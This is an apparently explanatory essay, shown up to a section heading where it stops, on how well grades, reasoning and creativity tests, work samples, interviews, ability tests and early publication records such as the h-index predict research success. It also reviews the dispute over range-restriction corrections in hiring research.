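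Fuse and colleagues traced 506 people who had gone through funded research master's programmes at two California universities and then applied for doctorates. Nearly nine in ten were admitted, whether their undergraduate average was above or below 3.0. Among students from San Francisco State whose outcome was known, 85 per cent of both groups finished the doctorate. Among those from California State University, Los Angeles, 90 per cent of students with averages below 3.0 finished, compared with 79 per cent of those above it.

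These students had spent their master's years doing research with a good deal of support, and those with poor undergraduate grades must have impressed someone to be admitted. The study therefore can't show that grades are uninformative about applicants straight from college. It does show that a strict 3.0 cutoff would have excluded more than 140 people who later earned doctorates.

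## Testing scientific reasoning and creativity directly

Admissions tests and grades don't require applicants to think up a hypothesis or design an experiment. Since the 1920s, psychologists have tried to test these skills directly. A good test would be especially useful for applicants from colleges that offer little chance to do research.

### Early tests of scientific aptitude

In 1929, D. L. Zyve of Stanford University published the Stanford Scientific Aptitude Test. Its eleven exercises covered skills such as spotting fallacies, withholding judgement when data are missing, and generalising from observations. Stevenson (1938), in *The Measurement of Scientific Aptitude in the Field of Student Personnel Work*, reproduces several items. One is set on a distant planet where gases do not obey the textbook laws, so that students cannot rely on memory. A gas there fills 100 cubic feet at a pressure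 of 1 pound per square inch, 50 cubic feet at 4 pounds, and 25 cubic feet at 16 pounds. Students must find its volume at 1,600 pounds. Halving the volume quadruples the pressure, so the pressure times the square of the volume is always 10,000 and the answer is 2.5 cubic feet.

Zyve gave the test to 50 research students in physics, chemistry and electrical engineering, and had two professors rate each student's aptitude for science. Scores correlated 0.74 with the ratings, which is very high for any test and probably overstates its validity. *The Attempted Construction and Validation of a Test for Scientific Aptitude* (Boyd, 1958) reports that later studies put the test's reliability at only 0.60. By the attenuation formula, a test that unreliable should correlate no more than about 0.77 with even a perfect measure of aptitude, yet Zyve reported 0.95 for the ten physicists.

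McGill University gave the test to 234 science students in 1932 and waited for them to graduate. Stevenson found that scores correlated 0.32 with fourth-year marks in physical science. The students' entrance marks in physical science correlated 0.62 with the same outcome. They also overlapped so much with the test that, on Stevenson's figures, adding the test to them would not have improved the forecast at all. (The thesis reports a small improvement, but its own correlations do not produce one.)

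General aptitude tests did about as well. In a study of 376 engineering students that Boyd describes, Zyve's test correlated 0.37 with science grades, and the quantitative part of an ordinary scholastic aptitude exam correlated 0.40. Departments therefore had no reason, based on these results, to prefer Zyve's test to one they already had. It may still have been useful for finding researchers, since grades are a poor measure of research.

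A study by Milton Mandell for the US Civil Service Commission came closer to the right criterion. It compared a battery of short tests with ratings of scientists' originality and ability in basic research. Most of the correlations were close to zero, perhaps because each test had so few items. The exception was a test of scientific knowledge, which correlated highly with ratings of originality among physicists, chemists and engineers. The GRE Subject Tests have a similar advantage over the General Test.

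After the Second World War, John Flanagan and colleagues at the American Institute for Research collected reports of effective and ineffective behaviour by research staff in 20 laboratories. From these they drew up a list of eight basic tasks, such as formulating hypotheses, planning an investigation and interpreting results. The institute used this material to build a test for selecting research personnel. Basing a test on real incidents makes it more likely to cover what researchers do, but researchers would still have to compare scores with later work to find out whether high scorers do better research.

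### Divergent thinking and remote associations

Other psychologists looked for a creative ability that would matter in any field. J. P. Guilford's tests measure divergent thinking, the ability to produce many different answers to an open question. A typical item asks people to list uses for a brick. Someone who writes "build a wall", "build a shed", "prop a door open" and "grind it up for pigment" gets four points for fluency, the number of ideas. They get three points for flexibility, the number of categories, because the two building ideas belong to the same one. If hardly anyone else thought of pigment, they also get a point for originality.

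In the Remote Associates Test, by Sarnoff and Martha Mednick, people see three words, such as cottage, Swiss and cake, and try to find a fourth that goes with all three (cheese). Each item has one right answer, which makes scoring easy but also makes the test more like an ordinary verbal puzzle.

Divergent-thinking scores correlate weakly with creative achievement. Kyung Hee Kim's 2008 meta-analysis found an average correlation of about 0.22, compared with 0.17 for IQ. A larger 2022 meta-analysis by Sameh Said-Metwaly and colleagues found 0.18 for divergent thinking. With a correlation of 0.2, selecting the top tenth of scorers would raise average achievement by about 0.35 standard deviations. These averages cover many fields, including the arts, and often rely on self-reported achievement.

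There is much less evidence on scientists, and it conflicts. Martha Mednick reported in 1963 that remote-associates scores correlated 0.55 with advisers' ratings of research creativity among 43 psychology graduate students. In 1975, Frank Andrews found almost no overall relationship between scores on the same test and how innovative scientists' projects were, although the two were associated among scientists who had secure jobs and the freedom to start new work. Perhaps creative people need a favourable setting to use their ability, but this pattern appeared only in some subgroups and needs to be replicated before a laboratory uses it in hiring.

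It is also unclear how many separate abilities these tests measure. *Formulating Hypotheses* (Cliff and Cliff, 1963) used tests meant to represent five abilities, including fluency, flexibility and originality. Its factor analysis could identify only one of the five, induction, the ability to work out a general rule from examples.

### Scoring the ideas of future psychologists

Frederiksen and Ward thought the existing creativity tests were too trivial to represent science. In *Measures for the Study of Creativity in Scientific Problem-Solving* (1978), they used Flanagan's list to design four tasks for applicants to graduate school in psychology. In Formulating Hypotheses, applicants read about a study and its results, then wrote possible explanations. One problem described 822 children, among whom those who weighed 1,000 to 1,499 grams at birth had an average IQ of 84.8, compared with 95.9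 for those who weighed 2,500 to 3,000 grams. In the other tasks, applicants criticised research proposals, solved problems of method, and devised ways to measure traits such as bigotry without using ratings or self-reports.

To score the answers, two of the four judges sorted a sample of 50 applicants' answers to each problem into categories by idea, and the other two tested and revised the categories. All four then ranked the categories by quality, so a scorer only had to assign each new answer to a category.

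Suppose an applicant suggests that poor nutrition in pregnancy explains the birth-weight result, and also that the lighter babies came from poorer families. If the judges had ranked these ideas 20 and 10 on a scale where 25 is best, the applicant would score 2 for number of ideas, 15 for average quality and 20 for highest quality. Applicants also marked the idea they thought was best. An applicant who marked the idea ranked 10 would score 10 for that choice, a sign of poor judgement about which idea to pursue. The last two scores were the number of unusual ideas and the number of ideas that were both unusual and good.

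About 3,600 applicants each answered two or three problems while taking the GRE's psychology exam in October 1973. In three of the four tasks, the number of ideas applicants had was almost unrelated to the ideas' average quality, but applicants with more ideas tended to have a somewhat better best idea, with correlations of 0.24 to 0.35. This pattern resembles Simonton's equal-odds rule for scientists' published work.

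People who did well on one task did not always do well on another. The correlations between tasks in average quality ranged from 0.06 to 0.63, so a single score for "scientific thinking" would have hidden large differences in performance across tasks. The tests also measured something the GRE did not. Even after correction for unreliability, the typical correlation with the GRE verbal score was 0.44 for quality and 0.20 for the number of ideas.

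In April 1975, Frederiksen and Ward sent the applicants a questionnaire about their first year of graduate school. Their main analysis used 251 psychology students, or about 60 for each task. They correlated the quality scores with dozens of outcomes, such as grades, publications and research activities. Of 462 correlations, 21 were statistically significant, while chance alone would produce about 23.

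The number of ideas was a slightly better predictor. Averaged over the four tasks, the counts correlated 0.13 to 0.19 with activities such as publishing, joint research and working with laboratory equipment. The number of unusual ideas correlated 0.24 with the total number of professional activities. These correlations are about as high as those for listing uses for a brick, although these tasks were far closer to real research.

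The quality of a student's ideas may still matter. Each student had answered only three problems, which made the scores unreliable, and first-year students have had little chance to do work of their own. The count scores may also partly reflect effort. The applicants knew that the experimental questions would not affect their GRE results, so those who wrote long answers anyway may have been hard workers, who also take on more projects.

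### Sternberg's tests of scientific reasoning

Robert Sternberg and colleagues at Cornell University have developed the largest recent set of tests. They start from the idea that past behaviour is the best predictor of future behaviour of the same kind, so a department that wants people who reason well about experiments should have applicants reason about experiments. *Measuring Scientific Reasoning for Graduate Admissions in Psychology and Related Disciplines* (Sternberg and Sternberg, 2017) introduced three tasks that recur throughout their later studies.

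In the hypothesis task, students list alternative explanations for an observation. For example, a girl cries whenever her nanny collects her from nursery school, and an observer blames a bad relationship with the nanny. Another explanation is that the girl doesn't want to stop playing. In the experiment task, students design a study to test a given claim, such as that coffee improves exam results. In the conclusion task, they judge whether a result supports a claim. One item describes 200 students who improved at mathematics after a new teaching programme. A good answer points out that there was no comparison group, so the students might have improved without the programme.

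Raters give one point for each valid hypothesis and mark the experiments and conclusions from 1 to 5. An experiment needs a suitable control group and must rule out other explanations to get a high mark. Agreement between two raters was 0.96 for the hypotheses, 0.78 for the experiments and 0.75 for the conclusions. Raters can therefore score open-ended answers consistently, at least when the problems are this simple.

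*The Relation of Scientific Creativity and Evaluation of Scientific Impact* (Sternberg, Todhunter and colleagues, 2020) added two tests in three studies with 219 students. In the scientific creativity test, students chose a question about human behaviour and described how they would study it, and a rater scored the answer from 0 to 5. In the scientific impact test, they sorted 20 published studies into ten highly cited and ten rarely cited. They also took two tests of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. In Letter Sets, they picked the odd one out from groups of letters, and in Number Series, they continued a sequence of numbers.

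The table shows how the combined score on the three original reasoning tasks correlated with the other tests.

| Study | Students | Scientific creativity | Scientific impact | Letter Sets | Number Series |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 59 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 54 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 106 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.26 |

Sternberg and colleagues conclude that scientific reasoning and creativity belong together and are largely distinct from fluid intelligence. The two smaller studies fit that conclusion, but the largest fits it less well. In the largest study, reasoning correlated as strongly with Letter Sets, a test meant to measure fluid intelligence, as with scientific creativity. Letter Sets had a weaker correlation with Number Series (0.26), which is meant to measure the same ability, than with reasoning. Correcting for unreliability raises the correlation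 between reasoning and Letter Sets to about 0.45.

Selection may also make the reasoning tests look more independent of general ability than they are. The students attended a selective university, and in the largest study their average SAT maths score was 746 out of 800. *The Relation of Tests of Scientific Reasoning to Each Other* (Sternberg, Wong and Sternberg, 2019), an earlier study of 88 students, found that scientific reasoning correlated negatively with SAT reading (−0.21) and maths (−0.29). A likely explanation for these unexpected correlations is that the university admitted students with lower SAT scores if they had other strengths.

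On the impact test, students sorted about three-quarters of the studies correctly, and they did nearly as well from titles alone as from titles with abstracts. But in the second study, the highly cited papers averaged about 7,000 citations and the others averaged one, and titles such as "Is painting by elephants in zoos as enriching as we are led to believe?" make the answer much easier to guess. In the first study, the highly cited papers also came from introductory psychology textbooks, and the participants were taking behavioural-science classes, so some may have recognised them. The task is much easier than predicting which of two good proposals will matter more, which is what a funder would want from an expert.

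In *Scientific Impact and Its Role in Scientific Reasoning*, Sternberg, Moravek and colleagues (2025) had 75 students design studies that they thought would have a high impact. Scores on this task grouped with scores on the reasoning tests. Scores for recognising high-impact work fell between those on the reasoning tests and those on the fluid intelligence tests. People who can recognise important work may therefore not be equally good at proposing it, though a sample of 75 is too small to be sure.

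### How answer format changes the test

Essays take time to mark, so a university with thousands of applicants would prefer multiple choice. To test what difference the format makes, Sternberg and colleagues gave 139 undergraduates some problems in each.

In one problem, Jasper gives half of his plants 50 millilitres of water and the other half 150. The plants with more water grow taller, and he concludes that the extra water helped. In the open format, students list other explanations. A student who suggests that the taller plants had more sunlight and richer soil would get two points. Adding that the shorter plants stood in the shade would earn no more points, because it repeats the sunlight explanation.

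In the multiple-choice format, students choose the most plausible of five explanations. The best option is that the taller plants also had more sunlight and nutrients. Another option, that the plants with less water had diseases, would probably earn a point in the open format but is wrong here. Students therefore score well by comparing explanations they are given, rather than by thinking of their own as in the open format.

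Multiple-choice scores correlated 0.33 with SAT reading, 0.25 with Number Series and 0.18 with Letter Sets. Open-format scores correlated 0.12, 0.05 and 0.08 with the same tests. The difference between formats was statistically significant for Number Series, but for SAT reading it was significant only on a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. The two formats correlated only 0.28 with each other.

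That last figure makes the formats look more different than they probably are. The reasoning items had a reliability of only 0.44. If each format was about that reliable, the correlation between the underlying skills would be roughly 0.64. Multiple choice may also have correlated better with the ability tests partly because it was more reliable. Still, a department that switched to multiple choice to save money would probably get a test more like the ones it already uses.

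### The missing follow-up

Sternberg's group tested about 800 students in the four papers, nearly all of them undergraduates, and followed none of them into research. Sternberg and Sternberg state that their study "is not predictive". People who do well on one of the reasoning tasks tend to do well on others, which is useful evidence that the tasks share something, but very weak evidence that any of them predicts good research. If two tests correlate 0.5 with each other, and one of them correlates 0.3 with later success, the other test's correlation with success could be anything from −0.68 to 0.98.

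These tests should have some predictive validity, because they are closer to research than anything in the GRE, and a researcher who can't see why an experiment needs a control group will waste a lot of time. But the problems take minutes, and someone else has usually chosen them. A student who can list six reasons why a child might cry may be bad at deciding which project to spend the next two years on. Most serious applicants to a doctoral programme may also do well on problems this simple, so their scores would differ little.

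A follow-up would probably need a few hundred working researchers to detect a weak correlation, and most undergraduates never become researchers, so a study that tested undergraduates would have to start with many more. Frederiksen and Ward had a much better starting sample, because their thousands of test-takers had already applied to graduate school. They recommended that future studies use complete tests and compare the scores with people's later professional careers.

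## Choosing between work samples and general ability tests

Psychologists who study hiring have compared the test scores of many thousands of employees with how well they do their jobs, mostly outside research. Tests of scientific reasoning still lack this kind of follow-up. The hiring studies bear on whether laboratories should test job candidates for a broad ability that helps with many tasks or have them do a piece of the actual work.

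### The reasoning behind each strategy

In 1968, the psychologists Wernimont and Campbell criticised employers for using tests as "signs" of general behavioural tendencies. They wanted employers to look at samples of the behaviour itself, as the National Academies' *Performance Assessment for the Workplace, Volume II* (1991) explains. Under their approach, an employer would search a candidate's work history for examples of what the job requires, and set a work sample or simulation if there were none.

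With a work sample, the employer doesn't have to work out which abilities the job needs. Suppose a laboratory asks candidates to find out why a chemical measurement gives different results on different days. Their success will depend on knowledge, reasoning and care in roughly the proportions that real troubleshooting demands. An ability test measures only the reasoning, but reasoning helps with almost every task, including tasks the employer can't foresee when hiring. It also helps people learn. Schmidt and Hunter (1998), in *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*, report that general ability predicts performance in job training with a validity of 0.56.

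Work samples suit only candidates who already know the job. A graduate who has never made a particular chemical measurement would fail a work sample that requires it, even if she could learn it in two weeks. The employer also has to build the work sample and find experts to mark it, while an ability test comes ready-made and can screen thousands of people. Ability tests make more sense when the employer will train whoever it hires, and when the candidates differ enough in ability for a test to separate them.

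Structured interviews fall somewhere between the two. The employer plans questions based on what the job requires and scores each answer. A laboratory might ask every candidate to describe an experiment that failed and what they did next. The answer is a sample of past behaviour, but only as the candidate reports it.

### The early estimates

In 1998, Schmidt and Hunter summarised 85 years of research on 19 ways of choosing employees. Work samples predicted job performance best, with a validity of 0.54, followed by general ability tests and structured interviews at 0.51. Schmidt and Hunter still recommended ability tests as the main test for most hiring because they were cheap and could be given to applicants who had never done the job. The validity of ability tests also rose with the complexity of the job, from 0.23 for unskilled work to 0.58 for professional and managerial work. A laboratory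 director who read this at the time would reasonably have started with an ability test.

The figure for work samples fell first. *A meta-analysis of work sample test validity* (Roth, Bobko and McFarland, 2005) re-examined the studies behind earlier reviews and found serious faults. An important 1974 review had counted some written tests of job knowledge as work samples. Some studies had compared only the highest and lowest thirds of employees, which exaggerates a correlation. If scores follow a bell curve, dropping the middle third raises a correlation from 0.30 to about 0.36.

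In other studies, the people who judged job performance had also run the work sample or knew the scores. Six correlations with this fault averaged 0.69. Without the faulty studies, the average was 0.26, or 0.33 after correction for noise in the performance measures. One of the remaining correlations came from job applicants and the rest from people already in the job. Roth and colleagues lacked the information to correct for range restriction, so 0.33 may be somewhat too low.

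### How a correction inflated the other figures

The estimate for general ability stood until 2022, when Sackett and colleagues argued that researchers had applied corrections for range restriction to the wrong studies. They accepted the correction formulas themselves.

Researchers usually check a hiring test in one of two ways. In a predictive study, they test applicants and compare the scores of those hired with their later performance. In a concurrent study, they test current employees and compare the scores with performance measured at about the same time. A predictive study can supply u, the ratio of spreads used in the correction, but a concurrent study usually can't because it doesn't test applicants.

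Reviewers filled this gap by averaging u over the studies that reported it and applying that average to all of them. But the studies that reported it were mostly predictive, and about 80 per cent of the studies in these reviews were concurrent. Employees in a concurrent study almost never got their jobs through the test under study. If a firm hired them on an interview, that narrowed their test scores only as far as interview performance and test scores go together:

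$$u_{\text{test}} = \sqrt{1 - r^2(1 - u_{\text{interview}}^2)}$$

Here r is the correlation between interview and test scores among applicants. If the firm hired the top tenth on the interview, u for the interview is 0.41. If r is 0.5, u for the test is 0.89, so the spread of test scores is only about a tenth smaller among those hired than among all applicants. Hiring the top tenth on the test itself would have reduced that spread by more than half.

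Using the wrong u can change the result considerably. Suppose a concurrent study has a validity of 0.30 after correction for noisy ratings. The direct-selection formula raises the validity to 0.41 with a u of 0.70 borrowed from predictive studies, but only to 0.33 with a u of 0.89. Sackett and colleagues recommend making no correction without a credible estimate of u, because the error from not correcting will usually be small.

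Their revised values are much lower than those of 1998. The last column gives the middle 80 per cent of estimated validities across settings.

| Predictor | 1998 validity | Revised validity | Range across settings |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 to 0.66 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 to 0.57 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 to 0.45 |
| General ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 to 0.49 |
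| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 to 0.39 |

The argument about corrections does not explain the falls in the table for work samples and job knowledge tests, because Schmidt and Hunter could not correct those figures for range restriction. The new value for work samples matches the one from Roth and colleagues.

The averages for work samples and ability tests are now too close to show which is better. Results for work samples vary less between settings, which may matter more to a cautious employer. Results for structured interviews vary widely, partly because the label covers both careful and careless designs. An employer designing one should probably focus on the questions and the scoring scale.

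The difference between structured and unstructured interviews matters more to a typical department, where professors often just chat with applicants. If the department admitted the top tenth of applicants by interview, a structured interview of average validity would raise later performance by 0.74 standard deviations, and an unstructured one by 0.33. According to SIOP, the 2022 paper suggests that employers judge other methods by what they add to a structured interview, whereas Schmidt and Hunter had judged them by what they added to an ability test.

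Employers may also prefer structured interviews because they exclude fewer Black applicants. The average score gap between White and Black candidates is 0.79 standard deviations on ability tests and 0.67 on work samples, but 0.23 in structured interviews.

### The dispute over the revised figures

Several psychologists think the new estimates are too low. Oh, Le and Roth (2023) argue in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation* that the basis on which a firm hired its employees could plausibly correlate as highly as 0.90 with the test under study, and that firms that hire 30 per cent of applicants or fewer are not unusual. They also argue that Sackett and colleagues' method underestimates the effect of range restriction.

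The first objection would matter most if the settings it describes were common. With a correlation of 0.90 and the top 30 per cent hired, u would be about 0.64, and leaving out the correction would be a large mistake. *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis* (Sackett, Berry and colleagues, 2023) replies that such settings are uncommon, and that researchers should correct whenever they have the information to do so.

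In *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, Ones and Viswesvaran (2023) point out that employers often re-check tests they have used for years, in which case current employees would already have been selected using the test under study. In *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023) add that missing information about range restriction is not evidence that there was none. They also cite a 1984 review by Schmitt and colleagues, which found similar validities in concurrent and predictive studies.

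Sackett, Berry and colleagues answer in *A reply to commentaries on "Revisiting the design of selection systems"* that the 1984 review supports their side. Ability tests had an average observed validity of 0.34 in concurrent studies, 0.30 in predictive studies where the employer had not used the test to hire, and 0.26 where the employer had. One would expect this pattern if hiring on a test narrows the range of its scores much more than hiring on something else does.

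The argument about general ability depends on u, the ratio of the spread of employees' test scores to the spread of applicants' scores. Most of the older evidence comes from the General Aptitude Test Battery, which the US Employment Service used in hundreds of validation studies. John Hunter, who analysed them, had no scores from applicants for each job, so he pooled employees from all the jobs and used their spread instead, which gave a u of 0.67. But a pool that mixes labourers with accountants is probably more varied than the applicants for either job.

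Ones and Viswesvaran defend Hunter's figure because it came from published data on each sample, but accept that applicants for a given job typically vary about 10 per cent less than the whole workforce. Sackett and colleagues cite a later reanalysis that found a u of 0.77, which becomes 0.86 after adjusting for that 10 per cent. The same method applied to a newer set of studies with about 38,000 people gives roughly 0.94.

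Applying the direct-selection formula to the revised validity of 0.31 raises it to 0.33 with a u of 0.94, 0.35 with a u of 0.86, and 0.44 with Hunter's u of 0.67. The choice of formula also matters. For professional and managerial jobs, which are the closest to research, the average observed correlation in Hunter's data was 0.32. Correcting only for noisy ratings, with a reliability of 0.60, raises it to 0.41. Ones and Viswesvaran report 0.58 after correcting for direct selection and 0.74 after correcting for indirect selection, which they prefer. So the same 36 studies could make an ability test look either moderately useful or better than any hiring method in the table, depending on the correction.

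Sackett and colleagues are right on the main point that researchers should not apply a correction from one kind of study to another without evidence that the two had similar range restriction. Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates*, also trace some of the inflation to using national norms instead of recent local applicants. But making no correction probably leaves the estimate slightly low, as Sackett and colleagues acknowledge. For the older studies, a validity in the mid-0.30s across all jobs seems about right. Several of the critics remain unconvinced and published a joint defence of ability testing in 2025 (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, *In defence of cognitive ability testing*).

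### Ability tests in this century

Newer studies give a lower figure still. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) combined 153 samples from this century, totaling 40,740 people. The average observed correlation between ability and job performance was 0.16. Correcting for noisy performance measures and, in the predictive studies only, for range restriction raised it to 0.22. An employer who chose the top tenth of applicants on a test with that validity would gain 0.39 standard deviations in performance, compared with 0.90 under the 1998 estimate.

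It isn't clear why the figure fell. Sackett and colleagues mention two possible reasons: there are fewer manufacturing jobs, and employers now expect more teamwork, which depends less on reasoning. The first fits poorly with the older data, in which ability predicted performance better outside manufacturing, so a shift away from factories should have raised the average. Teamwork is more plausible, because supervisors who rate employees partly on helping colleagues are measuring something an ability test is unlikely to predict.

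Ones and Viswesvaran suspected that many recent studies aimed to promote a new test and so tended to make general ability tests look weak. Sackett and colleagues checked for this by adding unpublished studies and comparing studies that found an advantage for a new test with those that did not. The validity of ability tests did not differ between the two groups. The check was preliminary, but it makes this bias a less likely explanation.

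The average of 0.22 covers many jobs that are simpler than research, so a laboratory shouldn't apply it directly to its own hiring. The laboratory also shouldn't assume that research will show the higher validity of complex jobs, because its candidates may already have passed several rounds of selection on ability, which leaves smaller differences in ability for another test to measure.

### Work samples of research

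Roth and colleagues included scientists in the highest of their five levels of job complexity and found no clear trend in the validity of work samples across levels. Work samples therefore seem to work in complex jobs too, although an average over many jobs can't show how well they identify good scientists.

Research institutions already use some very long work samples. In a laboratory rotation, a new doctoral student works in several laboratories for a few weeks or months each before joining one. In a predoctoral post, a graduate works as a research assistant for a year or two before starting a doctorate. Some employers also set trial projects, in which a candidate spends a few days or weeks on a real problem.

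The closest equivalent to a lab rotation in Schmidt and Hunter's summary is the job tryout. The employer hires people with little screening, watches them for six to eight months, and dismisses those who fall short. Tryouts had a validity of 0.44, which is good but not obviously better than that of an hour-long structured interview, and they are expensive. Schmidt and Hunter also warn that supervisors dislike dismissing people and often lower their standards to avoid it. A professor may do the same after working with a pleasant but weak rotation student for ten weeks.

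Direct evidence on work samples in research is mixed. Frederiksen and Ward's written tasks, which were short work samples, only weakly predicted students' early research activities. Fuse and colleagues studied funded master's programmes, which were much closer to a predoctoral post, and most of the students who went on to a doctorate finished it. But the programmes also trained these students, so their success doesn't show how well their work as assistants could have predicted it.

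A department that wants to validate its rotations should have each thesis rated by someone who doesn't know how the student's rotation went. If the professor who supervised the rotation also rates the thesis, the two ratings may agree because the professor formed an opinion early and kept it. Roth and colleagues found this fault in older studies.

The length of a work sample also affects what it measures. Sackett and colleagues distinguish maximum performance, which people reach when they try their hardest for a short time, from typical performance over months. Candidates on a two-day trial know they are being watched and will probably work as hard as they can. A rotation is better evidence of how a student usually works, which matters more in a five-year doctorate.

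A laboratory can also use work samples and ability tests together. With the revised validities and Schmidt and Hunter's estimate that the two correlate at 0.38, the best combination has a validity of about 0.39, compared with 0.33 for the work sample alone. The gain is worthwhile if the laboratory already has the ability scores, as it might from a candidate's graduate school application.

### How many tasks a work sample needs

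A candidate may do well on one research task because she happened to have read the right paper, then do badly on the next. More tasks average out this kind of luck. The Spearman-Brown formula shows by how much:

$$R_k = \frac{kr}{1 + (k-1)r}$$

Here r is the correlation between scores on two tasks, k is the number of tasks, and R is the reliability of the average score. The formula holds when the tasks are about equally good and luck on one is unrelated to luck on another.

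Sackett and colleagues describe a study that counted how many items supermarket cashiers processed per minute in four separate weeks. The correlation between any two weeks' speeds was 0.80 on average. From that, the Spearman-Brown formula predicts a reliability of 0.94 for the four weeks together, close to the 0.95 the study found. One week would almost have been enough, because scanning groceries is much the same task every time.

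Research tasks differ far more, as Frederiksen and Ward found. Suppose a laboratory hires the top tenth of candidates. Two tasks in its trial correlate at 0.25, and a perfectly reliable version of the trial would correlate at 0.50 with later research quality.

| Number of tasks | Reliability | Validity | Gain in average quality (standard deviations) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
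| 2 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.66 |
| 8 | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| 12 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.78 |

One task gives the laboratory half the benefit of a perfectly reliable trial. Four tasks give three-quarters, and going from eight to twelve adds very little. If each task takes half a day, four take two days, which a serious candidate might accept. Twelve would take six days, and many good candidates would drop out, especially those who already have jobs.

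Hiring more markers would not solve the problem, because two experts can agree perfectly about a candidate's answer to one task and still learn little about how she would do on another. Three laboratory rotations help more because each gives her a new research problem as well as a new supervisor. If ratings from different rotations correlate at 0.25, the average of three has a reliability of 0.50.

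A laboratory that has a week with each finalist would usually learn more from several short, varied tasks than from one long project, unless it mainly wants to know how a candidate copes with a problem that is still unsolved after several days.

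## Using early publication records

A scientist's first few papers are a work sample, much longer than any test a laboratory could set. But supervisors, co-authors and funders helped produce them. The papers also cover only a handful of projects early in a career, when many hiring decisions are made.

Published forecasts based on early publication records range from excellent to nearly useless. Much of the difference comes from what researchers chose to forecast. Some predicted a scientist's total citations, which include citations to papers already written, while others predicted only the success of new papers.

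### A formula for the future h-index

Hirsch (2007) reported in *Does the h-index have predictive power?* that the h-index predicted future achievement better than total citations, citations per paper or the number of papers. In 2012, Daniel Acuna, Stefano Allesina and Konrad Kording tried to improve on the h-index in *Nature*. According to The Transmitter's *Crystal ball*, they started with more than 38,000 biologists from a website that records who trained whom, and matched them with citation data from Scopus. They kept scientists who met minimums for papers and citations and whose first paper was 5 to 12 years old. Northwestern University's *Predicting the Future Success of Scientists* (2012) reports a final sample of 3,293 scientists, 3,085 of them neuroscientists.

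Their formula adds up five weighted measures:

- the current h-index
- the square root of the number of papers
- the number of years since the first paper
- the number of different journals the scientist has published in
- the number of papers in a few top journals, such as Nature and Neuron

Acuna and colleagues fitted a separate set of weights for each forecast length. The number of papers, the variety of journals and the number of papers in top journals mattered more in longer forecasts.

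*Predicting h-index*, a researcher's blog post, reports that the formula's R² (the share of variance it accounts for) was 0.92 one year ahead, 0.67 five years ahead and 0.48 ten years ahead. These correspond to correlations of 0.96, 0.82 and 0.69, far higher than any in the studies of admissions tests or hiring. Northwestern, where Acuna and Kording worked, suggested that committees could use the formula alongside peer judgement in hiring, tenure and funding decisions.

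The blogger tried the formula on her own record from two years earlier, when her h-index was 12. It predicted 19, and the actual figure was 17. The error of two is small relative to her total h-index but large relative to the change, since the formula predicted a gain of seven and she gained five.

### Counting old papers again

An h-index never falls, so every future value includes today's value. The example below uses four invented scientists to show how much this can inflate a forecast's apparent accuracy.

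| Scientist | h-index now | Gain over five years | h-index in five years |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| 4 | 10 | 5 | 15 |

A scientist's current h-index has a correlation of 0.91 with their h-index in five years (R² = 0.83), but zero correlation with the gain over that period, so it does not help a committee work out who will improve most. In Nature's *Divinations of academic success may be flawed* (2013), the physicist Raj Kumar Pan compares this to measuring a child's height. A child who is 150 centimetres tall this year will be at least about that tall next year, so a forecast can be close without predicting any of the growth.

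Pan was one of the physicists who worked out the size of the problem. Penner, Pan and colleagues (2013), in *On the Predictability of Future Impact in Science*, imagine that a scientist's h-index grows by a random amount each year, unrelated to the growth in any other year. If everyone draws from the same distribution, the variance between scientists grows in proportion to the years that have passed. After t years, a forecaster has seen t of the t + Δt random amounts that will make up the h-index Δt years later. The current h-index therefore accounts for this share of the variance:

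$$R^2 = \frac{t}{t + \Delta t}$$

The next table applies this formula to scientists in their eighth year, near the middle of the range in Acuna's sample.

| Years ahead | R² of Acuna's formula | R² if growth is pure luck |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 0.44 |

The similarity doesn't prove that careers are random. Acuna and colleagues left out people with few papers or citations, and narrowing a sample this way tends to lower R², so the formula may have done better than the comparison suggests. But the forecasts would be nearly as accurate if careers depended on luck alone, so they can't be evidence, as Northwestern claimed, that important discoveries come from hard work and not from luck.

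Penner and colleagues confirmed the problem with data from 762 careers in physics, biology and mathematics. They created artificial careers by randomly reassigning the yearly gains in physicists' h-indices. A model that used only the current h-index predicted these careers far better than the five-part formula predicted the real ones. In another test, R² was still high after they shuffled each year's papers among the scientists to give everyone the same chance of writing a highly cited one.

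### Mixing career stages

Acuna's formula also gained accuracy from pooling scientists at different career stages. A scientist in her twelfth year usually has a higher h-index than one in his third, and probably still will a decade later. Predicting this raises a model's measured accuracy but is little help to most committees, which choose between applicants of similar seniority.

When Penner and colleagues pooled all career stages, the formula had an R² of about 0.75 even 15 years ahead, for both eminent physicists and eminent biologists. Only ten years ahead, it was 0.63 for biologists in their third year and 0.73 for those in their fifth. Counting old papers raises all these figures, and the team had picked these scientists for their success.

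Ordinary applicants are harder to predict. In *The case for caution in predicting scientists' future impact* (2013), the same group applied the formula to 100 assistant professors of physics, two from each of the top 50 American departments. The formula predicted the h-index reasonably well for up to six years when all career stages were pooled, but did much worse when the researchers used only the record from the first, second or third year after a scientist's first paper.

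Acuna replied in Nature that the formula was still better than the current h-index alone, which committees were already using. He also said that it was a framework and that other fields should fit their own versions. This is a fair defence against the charge that the formula fails outside neuroscience. But Miguel García-Pérez, who found that it predicted psychologists' h-indices poorly, also found that the simpler assumption that researchers will keep publishing and being cited at their recent rate gave forecasts just as accurate as those Acuna's team had reported.

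### Forecasting new papers

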